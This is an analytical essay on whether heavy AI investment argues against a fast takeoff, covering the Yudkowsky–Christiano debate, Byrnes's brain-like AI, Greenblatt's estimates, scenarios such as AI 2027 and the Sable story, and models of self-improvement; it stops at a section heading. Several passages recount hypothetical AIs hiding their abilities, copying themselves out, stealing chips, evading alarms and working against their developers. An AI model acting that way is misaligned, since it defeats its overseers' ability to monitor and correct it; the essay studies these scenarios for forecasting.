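Yudkowsky compared the Wright Flyer with total spending on machines for travel, and the first atomic pile and bomb with total spending on military research. An observer could not have learned much about what was coming from either total. He thought this was common because advances often happen "where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", so only one group may be trying something. He counted AlphaGo as another case, since the billions that companies were then spending on better software were not going into Go. The pile is a better example than the bomb because the bomb had a gigantic budget of its own.

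He also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, since prototypes tend to be far ahead of anything a company can sell, and a prototype that almost works may be worth very little. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Similarly, about an hour before a nuclear pile first sustained a chain reaction, there was one that almost could. If AI is like this, Christiano's investor who spends half the money six months earlier gets a system that doesn't work.

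Yudkowsky borrowed the term "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could find out but that few yet know. As Yudkowsky read it, Christiano's forecast requires AI to have no secrets left by the time AGI is near. Nobody could then put $1 billion of computing power into the key path before anyone else had put in $100 million, because many powerful groups would already know which path it was and how much it would earn. Yudkowsky did not think the world worked that well. In a world without secrets, he said, vaccine factories would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared, because somebody would have foreseen how profitable they would be.

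Christiano doubted that the key path could stay separate from the rest of AI. A technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with existing uses of machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff", so somebody would already be using it and paying for it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the conversation later, restated his view using the Wright Flyer. The Flyer was a poor aircraft, and aeroplanes changed travel only after decades of investment. It broke the trend in height flown, which hardly anyone was trying to improve, but not the trend in the cost of travelling a mile, which many people were trying to improve. On this reading, early systems such as OpenAI's GPT-1 were AI's first flight, and AI is now in the long, expensive period that follows.

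Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, answered that a technology's physical properties mostly determine how bad its first version is, so the history of other inventions is only weak evidence about AGI. That seems right, but it weakens Yudkowsky's examples as much as Cotra's. The Wright Flyer shows that a small group can do something new alongside a rich industry, but not that the first AGI would be powerful from the start.

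The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, is an example from machine learning. Ten days after the first conversation, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer. Christiano looked at the original paper and estimated that the design reduced the computing power needed about a hundredfold for translating English into German and about tenfold for English into French. He admitted that this was more than he would have guessed and counted against his view. But he still thought such gains shrink as a field grows, and said that a team of ten or twenty people finding a hundredfold improvement shortly before AI transformed the world would be very far from what he expected.

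Carl Shulman, another participant, thought the "secrets" view needed two unlikely things to happen at once. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly near the end anyway, as AI systems began to improve hardware and software. He thought a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle", because leaps of that size are very rare in computer science. His objection is weaker against someone like Byrnes, who thinks the leap could come without the acceleration.

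Yudkowsky conceded that the path to the jump might run straight through the most heavily funded work, though this sounded less like the history he knew, in which somebody usually had to depart a little from what others were doing. (He added that historians might prefer the interesting cases.) Even then he expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors", but he put off arguing for the discontinuity. He also pointed out that the chipmaker TSMC had an advantage over rivals that were investing billions, as Intel had before it. Elsewhere in the conversation he relied on thresholds, such as the point where an AI's improvements start to compound, which could produce a jump wherever investors put their money.

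### Byrnes's brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes claims that the money is going into the wrong kind of AI. To meet his standard for AGI, an AI should be able, for example, to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He doesn't expect large language models ever to do this, no matter how companies train them or what software they add. But people can do it, so he reasons that some algorithm can too.

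His explanation is that language models get most of their power from imitation. Training them to predict human text quickly gives them an enormous range of existing human knowledge, but he thinks it then becomes unclear how to improve them much further. Humans learn differently. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it.

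Byrnes's main evidence for a better method is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. Nobody knows how it works, but the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Humans then used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack, and that companies are making up for this with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

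He guesses that an AI with this core could match a human in ability and speed on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers could train it on similar hardware. Training would then take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks, which tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford.

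Byrnes guesses that only zero to 30 person-years of research would separate a method that looks irrelevant from superintelligence, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* has millions. He reasons that a brain-like system can't copy human competence from text, so it has to learn from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the difficult work would come before anyone was impressed, particularly because a new method would attract little attention until it did something language models could not. Once the system reached human level, developers could make it larger, run it faster and copy it a million times.

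Byrnes also argues that gradual progress would require an obstacle that is slow to fix. It would have to let the new method do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of such an obstacle, so he expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly to happen within a single training run. The jump he expects doesn't depend on the AI improving itself, although that could make it faster still.

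If all this is correct, the usual economic warning signs would be missing. The developers would not need revenue to pay for computers, and their engineers would do better to improve the system than to prepare it for customers. The system might reach superintelligence before anyone sold it or even used it much inside the laboratory. Investors would spend about as much on language models as they would if no better method existed, so their spending would be almost no evidence for or against a sharp jump.

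The boom would still make the jump larger. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips already in the world to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. The data centres that companies had built for language models would provide hardware for the successor to those models.

### Why nobody has found it yet

The obvious objection is that someone would already have found a method this valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he lists some ideas that people could have had years earlier. They include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which moved some of the wood to where players most often hit the ball. He adds nuclear chain reactions, with some hesitation, and the statistics of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

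These examples show that people overlook good ideas, but suitcases and baseball bats never had thousands of well-paid researchers looking for improvements. Nuclear physics had many able researchers, but the chain reaction depended on discoveries that had only just been made. Byrnes answers that brain-like AI may also be waiting for a discovery. That is possible, but it makes the cheap secret look less like a suitcase wheel and more like an ordinary hard scientific problem. Researchers have worked on this one for decades and, according to Byrnes himself, have spent billions of dollars trying to understand how the cortex works.

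Byrnes has a better explanation for why the money might not go to the next kind of AI. In a February 2026 interview, he and Liron Shapira, host of the *Doom Debates* podcast, compared language models to aeroplanes and the next kind of AI to rockets. Byrnes said that someone who invents a heat-resistant tile for a spacecraft has not improved aeroplanes and has produced almost nothing that people will pay for. Likewise, a component of brain-like AI might not improve any current product, so companies would dismiss it. This directly answers Christiano's remark that it's all the same stuff, but it depends on the components being useless separately, which nobody has shown.

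### Whether a weak version would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Byrnes in 2025. He accepted that a much better method might exist, but he thought people would build a bad version of it first and combine it with language models, so much of the gain would arrive as part of the existing trend. He also expected the method to work first at enormous scale, with someone using a very large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

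A simple core doesn't imply a short development period either. Greenblatt said that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from there to current systems took years of work. He proposed efficiency as the obstacle that Byrnes couldn't identify. An early brain-like system might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts, and reducing that to the brain's level would take a while.

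The two also disagreed about AlphaZero. Byrnes cites it as a system that took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little to go beyond it. Greenblatt estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power raised its playing strength by two to four standard deviations of human ability. Going from a skilled player to well above the best human would then take roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. That increase is small if the early system runs on ten chips, because data centres already have far more, but it is a serious obstacle if the system already fills a data centre. The disagreement therefore depends on how much computing power the first working version would need.

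Byrnes thought that adding imitation to a brain-like system would hinder it. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she learns by asking what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would get in the way. He also said that a mixture no better than existing language models wouldn't contradict him, because his claim was only about how far a system would be from superintelligence once it could do things those models can't. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from imitation, and that engineers could make better use of it than brains do.

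Another reader argued that evolution makes small changes which each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that help individually. Someone else replied that inventors developed the steam engine through cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a good defence of Byrnes if researchers succeed by reverse-engineering the brain, but it doesn't help much if they succeed by trying things and keeping what works, which is how most machine learning has developed.

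### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team, with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips, would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group built powerful AI. He assumed that other groups weren't deliberately holding back. He said he might go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

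Greenblatt's 3% figure covers only an extreme version of what Byrnes expects. A small group that took a year, or used a hundred chips, would fit Byrnes's general picture but would not count toward the 3%.

Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a broader possibility, that a new method or a sudden large piece of algorithmic progress would produce a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He equated two years with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He put the chance of a jump that size at any time before extreme superintelligence at about 20%. He thought that people working on AI safety tended to underrate the possibility.

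The 10% doesn't depend on a small team making the discovery, which could easily happen inside one of the companies doing the spending. A two-year leap also doesn't have to take AI all the way from modest to overwhelming ability. But Greenblatt thought that more computing power, research and help from AI would all make such a leap more likely. On that view, the boom pays for some of the conditions that could produce a jump. Greenblatt still read the investment as modest evidence for a slower takeoff, at about two to one.

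His estimates don't depend heavily on language models reaching AGI or superintelligence. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gave about 65% to language models having more or less scaled up to it, or to the full automation of AI research, and perhaps 30% to superintelligence arriving by roughly the same route. He expected gradual progress mostly because new technologies tend to start out bad, and because people usually achieve things first with a lot of computing power. So even if Byrnes is right about language models, his case for a sharp jump still depends on his separate claim that the new method would need little computing power and would be fully developed almost as soon as it was useful.

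### What the results of 2026 do to the premise

By February 2026 Byrnes had stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He told Shapira that it had never been the right word, because they would keep improving in some ways, as chess programs do. When Shapira pressed him on what they could already do, he said he had never had a firm prediction but supposed he would once have been surprised by it. He still expected a new kind of AI to go from obscurity to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

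Byrnes also kept his central claim, that language models can't keep building on their own discoveries. People invented mathematics and science over thousands of years with nobody supplying the answers. He thinks millions of language models in a sealed box could not do the same, because what they work out while running doesn't become part of their permanent knowledge. He expected them to be better at imitating what people do in minutes, or perhaps hours, than in weeks or months. Shapira pointed out that METR, a group that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people, already had figures as high as fourteen hours, though its test was running out of hard enough problems.

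The most interesting test involved a problem that Byrnes had used as an example. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he noted that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He added that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof, and that the proof might turn out to be elegant once somebody found it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed.

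The proof supports part of what Byrnes said about hidden ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started in an easier area of mathematics and steered the work towards one where he might combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Generations of excellent mathematicians had therefore missed a workable combination of ideas. The length of the code doesn't show whether the central idea is simple, because a formal proof must spell out every step.

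It is harder to reconcile with his account of language models. In the interview, Byrnes said they succeed at Olympiad problems because they have seen tens of thousands of similar ones, which people solve with a limited set of techniques. No known technique had settled the Riemann hypothesis. Building 17 million lines of connected argument is also a very long task by human standards. A library of checked results may partly make up for a model's inability to learn permanently, since Claude can rely on an earlier result without remembering how it was proved. Byrnes could fairly reply that Alpöge was steering, and that few subjects outside mathematics and software let a computer check each step.

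Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed this problem in 2021. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of an automated proof before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave about a 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world if the end was a long way off, and 40% if it was within about five years. He suggested that a proof before any large AI-driven growth would fit his expectations better than Christiano's. The proof did come before such growth, although Alpöge's part in it makes "automated" a stretch. Since Yudkowsky expected little such growth before the end, their figures are roughly comparable, and they make the result at most two-to-one evidence in his favour. Christiano had said a proof would not surprise him much. Yudkowsky also warned that the problem might suit existing methods even while "great algorithmic gaps" separated them from AGI, so on his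 view the proof doesn't show that language models are on the right path.

The results of 2026 should therefore lower confidence that language models will stop well short of superintelligence, though they still might. The results don't affect the evidence from the brain, which still shows that high intelligence can run on far less power and data than a language model uses. A much more efficient method could exist even if language models reach superintelligence. But in that case the companies building data centres would reach it first, and their spending would have been on the path to the jump.

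An intermediate possibility is that language models themselves discover the better method. Byrnes considered this and predicted that they would be helpful research tools in the same category as Google or a programming library. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but it looks weaker now that a language model has supplied a crucial step in a search that mathematicians had failed to complete since 1859. If language models can help find ideas that specialists have missed, then money spent on them also pays for the search for their replacement, and the laboratories with the most computing power can do the most searching.

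## The reply that the jump happens inside a well-funded laboratory

If the companies with the most computing power are the most likely to find the next method, proponents of fast takeoff can argue that the jump will happen at one of them instead of in a small, poorly funded team. Investment in AI would then fund the computers on which a modest AI becomes an overwhelmingly powerful one, so heavy spending would contribute to the jump instead of being evidence against it. Several of the best-known recent accounts of fast takeoff take this form, though they disagree about how well funded the laboratory is and how long the jump takes.

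### From DeepMind to Galvanic

Yudkowsky sketched such a story in 2021, in comments on an essay by Christiano that the two published with their conversation. DeepMind is using an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The next generation works on its own design and gets substantially better at rebuilding AIs. The excited staff give it ten times as much computing time and, after some debate, decide not to alert an outsider. The result is general enough to notice the humans and hide its abilities from them. It then builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals more chips. Yudkowsky warned readers that his view did not depend on this story. He meant it as a counterexample to the idea that a system with 95% of the final technology must have a similar share of the impact. He expected AI to go from mediocre to great at improving itself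 in about a month, or possibly an hour.

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a jump inside a laboratory with an industrial budget. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* put the cost of the computers behind GPT-4 at about $500 million and extended the trend to tens of billions of dollars for the largest cluster of 2026 and hundreds of billions for that of 2028. He thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he wrote that the jump would begin once an AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher. The laboratory could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers instead of a few hundred, and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He considered an overnight jump implausible because experiments would still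 need computing power. In his more cautious version, research speeds up in stages between 2026 and 2029.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. It starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In March 2027 it has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that programs better and faster than any human, and by December it has superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years, and the slow end of that range would not be a fast takeoff. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for the superhuman programmer by a year and a half, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that their timelines have since shrunk dramatically.

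Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published their own version in September 2025, in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, a company called Galvanic trains a model, Sable, with a new method. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling, quotes the main passages. Sable performs better the more machines it runs on, because they share memories and work as one mind. Galvanic gives it a set of mathematics problems and runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, in which it does as much thinking as a person could in about 14,000 years. By the end it has developed ways of thinking that the company's alarms don't detect. The takeover takes longer, since Sable has to gain control of its successors and build specialised models for biomedical work.

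| Scenario | Money | Computing power | Length of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2021 sketch | $100m, in a related example | Ten times the earlier computing time | An hour to a month |
| Situational Awareness | A cluster costing $100bn or less | Tens of millions of chips by 2027 | Probably about a year; a few months to a few years |
| *AI 2027* | $40bn a year on computing in 2026 | Hardware worth $200bn, drawing 6 gigawatts, in 2026 | Nine months |
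| Sable | About $10bn (estimate) | 200,000 chips | Sixteen hours for the first step |

The estimate for Sable uses Aschenbrenner's figures of $25,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip and about the same again for everything around it.

These budgets no longer look unusual. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is more than OpenBrain spends in the same year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was already using more than eight times as much computing power as Sable needs, if Sable's chips are like H100s.

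Aschenbrenner also forecast the boom. He expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, with investment running ahead of revenue. The four largest firms' capital budgets for this year already exceed his 2026 figure, though not all of that money is for AI. This spending should not have surprised anyone who accepted his version of fast takeoff. But he wrote just after Nvidia's data-centre sales had risen more than sixfold in a year, so his forecast deserves less credit than Christiano's 2018 forecast.

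### How steady spending could produce a sudden lead

One way a laboratory could pull ahead is by keeping its methods secret, since published discoveries soon help its rivals too. But the people who rely most on secrecy in their scenarios don't expect it to work very well. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner guessed that better algorithms might soon give American laboratories as large an advantage over Chinese ones as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He also thought the American laboratories' security was so poor that China would steal the algorithms. In *AI 2027*, many of OpenBrain's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, its employees live with people from rival companies, and Chinese spies steal an entire model.

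A laboratory can also use its best model for research instead of selling it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house from January 2027, and the model triples the pace of the company's work on algorithms. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, whoever has the best model first may pull further ahead. Even if they don't, withholding a model from users frees computing power for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users. By turning those users away, OpenAI could roughly double its computing power for research without buying more chips.

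*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, expected leading companies to move in that direction, devoting about 35% of their computing power to research experiments and another 20% to generating training data by the end of 2027. OpenAI has so far moved the other way, with research taking a smaller share of its computing power in 2025 than in 2024. Customers help pay for the machines, so a laboratory that gives up customers needs investors willing to cover the lost revenue.

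Large training runs could make progress more abrupt even if the research behind them is continuous. Aschenbrenner suggested that automated researchers would test their ideas on small models and save the improvements for one or two big runs during the year. Each new model would then be a much larger step than usual.

A new method can also run at full scale as soon as it works, because the machines already exist. Sable is the clearest example, and Byrnes expects something similar when brain-like AI takes over the data centres built for language models.

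### What the laboratory has and what the public sees

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. People outside the company saw a large improvement all at once, but some of its staff had been working with the model for seven months. A jump in what the public can use may therefore reflect only the timing of a release. A fast takeoff requires a jump in the capability of the best system in existence, released or not.

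This distinction came up in 2021 when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex. Yudkowsky thought Codex was surprisingly good compared with the next-best coding assistant, by which he meant the previous one people could use, not earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano answered that such models improve continuously as developers make them larger. Both could be right, since the technology could have improved continuously between product releases.

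The gap between the two views is extreme in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-1 in late 2026 and nothing better until July 2027, when it releases a reduced version of Agent-3 that outperforms the company's typical employee. By then OpenBrain has been using the full Agent-3 internally for about four months. The public first hears of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, when someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times* in October.

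This also affects Christiano's argument about investors, which relies on the profits from selling slightly weaker systems first. A laboratory that keeps its best model in-house gives up most of those profits. It might keep the model if it were worth more as a researcher than as a product, or if it could do something dangerous. But when rivals are close behind, a laboratory that withholds a model loses customers to them. Even OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once competitors have caught up with its previous model.

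### How far apart the laboratories are

The leading laboratories have similar computing resources. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceX's AI arm 0.6 million. By these estimates, the largest of the five had less than three times as much computing power as the smallest. The estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

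AI computing power is becoming more concentrated, as Dean predicted. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total tripled. But Anthropic's was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's. Dean expected the largest two or three companies each to have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, so the forecast behind *AI 2027* gives its leading company at least one rival with roughly as much computing power.

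The leading models are also close in capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which GPT-4 led for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and models typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Seven weeks probably understates how long one company can stay ahead, because the model that takes the lead can come from the same company as the one it replaces.

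Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern in a ranking based on people's votes between models. In March 2026, Anthropic, in first place, led OpenAI, in fourth, by 22 Elo points. At that gap, voters would prefer the top model to the fourth about 53% of the time. The ranking measures how much people like the models' answers, though, and is weak evidence of who has the best automated researcher.

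Models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, with no obvious jump.

All of these comparisons use released models, which is a serious limitation because the theory is about unreleased ones. Edwards and Emberson note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) that companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems, so the true gap between open and closed models is probably larger than their estimate.

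The best-documented case from 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April the company announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to fix them before the public had access. In June, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other causes may have contributed, but an AI that most people couldn't use had probably begun to affect the software they relied on. This fits the prediction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, that AI would frighten people with hacking before bioterrorism.

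Mythos shows that a laboratory can have an important capability before the public does. It is much weaker evidence for a secret jump, because Anthropic announced the model and let outsiders use it. The leading companies have also talked openly about how fast their internal work is going. When METR published a report from inside Anthropic in November, Mowshowitz asked why anyone had needed it to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. A well-kept secret would leave no public record, but the evidence so far points to gaps of months between what laboratories have and what the public has.

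### Whether a lead of months is enough

Gradualists expect roughly this from competition, because rivals with similar budgets try similar ideas and none of them stays ahead for long. This is why Christiano thought that nobody would manage another AlphaZero once the industry had invested trillions.

Aschenbrenner answers that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress has become fast enough. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, but seven weeks later. The gap in their abilities is the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. At 14 index points a year, the gap is about two points, which few customers would notice. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the gap would be about 19 points, more than the best models now gain in a year. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain in September 2027, but OpenBrain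 is by then making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

Aschenbrenner thought that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down an enemy's military by hacking. He compared a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's technological advantage of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

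The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the assumption that progress will become ten times faster, which the evidence on budgets and released models does not show. The leader would also have to use its advantage before the follower caught up. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the United States slows down to make its AI safer, and China's AI becomes superintelligent too. The American side is stronger, but it bargains with the Chinese AI and gives it some of the resources of deep space.

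Close competition makes it harder for one laboratory to dominate the others, but it doesn't prevent them all from making the jump within a few months of each other. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2021 that if several groups had technology capable of transforming the world, one of them would push it all the way. Rivalry could even make a jump more likely. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's managers are reluctant to stop using Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them, partly because DeepCent is so close. A gradualist can reply that competition also uses up the easy improvements, and the steady rise in Epoch AI's index is consistent with that.

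Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. This suggests that a timescale of months no longer separates the two camps as clearly as it once did, though it doesn't mean Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's theory, since he always expected the last stage to be quick.

### What this version gives up

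Proponents who place the jump inside a well-funded laboratory give up the idea that a small team with modest hardware will probably win. They also give up much of the surprise, because investors, governments and rival companies can all see that somebody is trying to build AGI, even if they don't know how far the work has gone. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* also replace Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" with something closer to a year.

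Yudkowsky and Soares keep more of the original speed, but they need Sable to have abilities that current models lack, such as thinking as one mind across 200,000 chips. The video retelling replaces that mind with many copies of something closer to a present-day language model, because its makers thought more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. This makes the story easier to believe but removes one of the book's reasons for expecting so much to happen in a single night.

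The laboratory version fits the boom much better than the basement version, but it is harder to distinguish from Christiano's forecast. In *AI 2027*, the world has a trillion dollars' worth of AI hardware in use by the end of 2026, the stock market has risen 30% in a year, and AI has begun to take jobs. Christiano would have expected much of that too. The two views differ mainly over what happens once AI does most of the research, so data-centre budgets can't show which is right.

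## The reply that self-improving AI is not smoothed by spending

Once AI does most of the research behind new AI, each advance speeds up the next, and steady investment no longer guarantees steady progress. Christiano argued in 2018 that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the gap between them could be very short, because a feedback loop behaves quite differently on either side of a threshold. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, where the chain reaction can die down in one reactor and grow out of control in another of almost identical design.

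### The threshold

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Yudkowsky compared a reactor with a factor of 0.999 to one with a factor of 1.001. If both start with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 left and the second has about 22 billion.

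The builders of the second reactor can add uranium a little at a time, and each addition lets slightly fewer neutrons escape, until the factor passes 1. If AI research works like this, investors could pay for a long series of modest improvements, and the one that crosses the threshold might look no more impressive than the ones before it.

The crossing would also be hard to notice, since at 1.001 each generation is only 0.1% larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI development with a similar threshold. Its "reproduction number" is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, after losses in testing and engineering, divided by how quickly further research gets harder. Improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next when this number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1.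 A system that had only just passed 1 would look like ordinary acceleration for a while, and plenty of chips and human effort can produce rapid progress even below 1. The steepness of a benchmark trend therefore doesn't show whether AI has begun to improve itself explosively.

### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Whether AI research has passed such a threshold depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson imagined an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Three papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same computers can then run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes four papers. The two copies write them in two months, so progress speeds up even though improvements have become harder to find. If the next doubling takes eight papers, the two copies need four months, and progress slows down. At six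 papers, twice as many as the previous doubling took, the pace stays the same.

Daniel Eth and Davidson used a general version of this model in March 2025. Software quality, S, grows in proportion to C^r, where C is all the research done so far and r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of C. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But the AI doing that research now works twice as fast, so the time each doubling takes is multiplied by 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r). When r is above 1, this factor is below 1, and each doubling is quicker than the last. Davidson's four-paper case corresponds to an r of about 2.4, and his eight-paper case to about 0.7.

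If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months, then 6, then 4.2, and the total never exceeds about 41 months, however many doublings follow. Taken literally, the model implies that software becomes infinitely good in less than three and a half years, so the model has to break down before then. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and the total time has no limit.

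| r | First four doublings (months) | Ten doublings, if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | 24.6 years | 24.6 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first doubling takes 12 months, all ten take more than three years even with an r of 2, which is too long for a fast takeoff if superintelligence requires the full thousandfold gain. If the first takes one month, all ten take about two years with an r of 0.8, although each doubling is slower than the last. So an r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff, and the starting speed matters at least as much.

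Davidson also warned in his talk that a self-improvement loop that eventually dies out could still make progress ten times faster for a while. Algorithmic efficiency had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold speed-up would bring four orders of magnitude in one year. He compared that to going from GPT-2 almost to GPT-4, but starting from an AI that could already do the work of a lab's best researchers.

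The evidence on r is thin. Davidson cited Epoch AI's work on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which suggested that each doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the previous one. That puts r just above 1, but he called the data extremely noisy, and algorithms for recognising images may not resemble those for AGI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. Because research effort and software quality are hard to measure, the paper calls for experiments instead of more analysis of old data.

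The model's simplifications could also make it understate or overstate the explosion. It treats better software as a way to run more copies of the same researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this as an explosion in efficiency, or labour, and therefore something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI already does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and models better technology as both getting more research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

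If those human tasks made up a tenth of the work on every project, and AI did the rest instantly, research would be ten times as fast. Cutting the human share to a hundredth would make it a hundred times as fast. Steady progress in automation could therefore speed up research only a little for a long time and then a great deal near the end, whatever the value of r.

### What money changes

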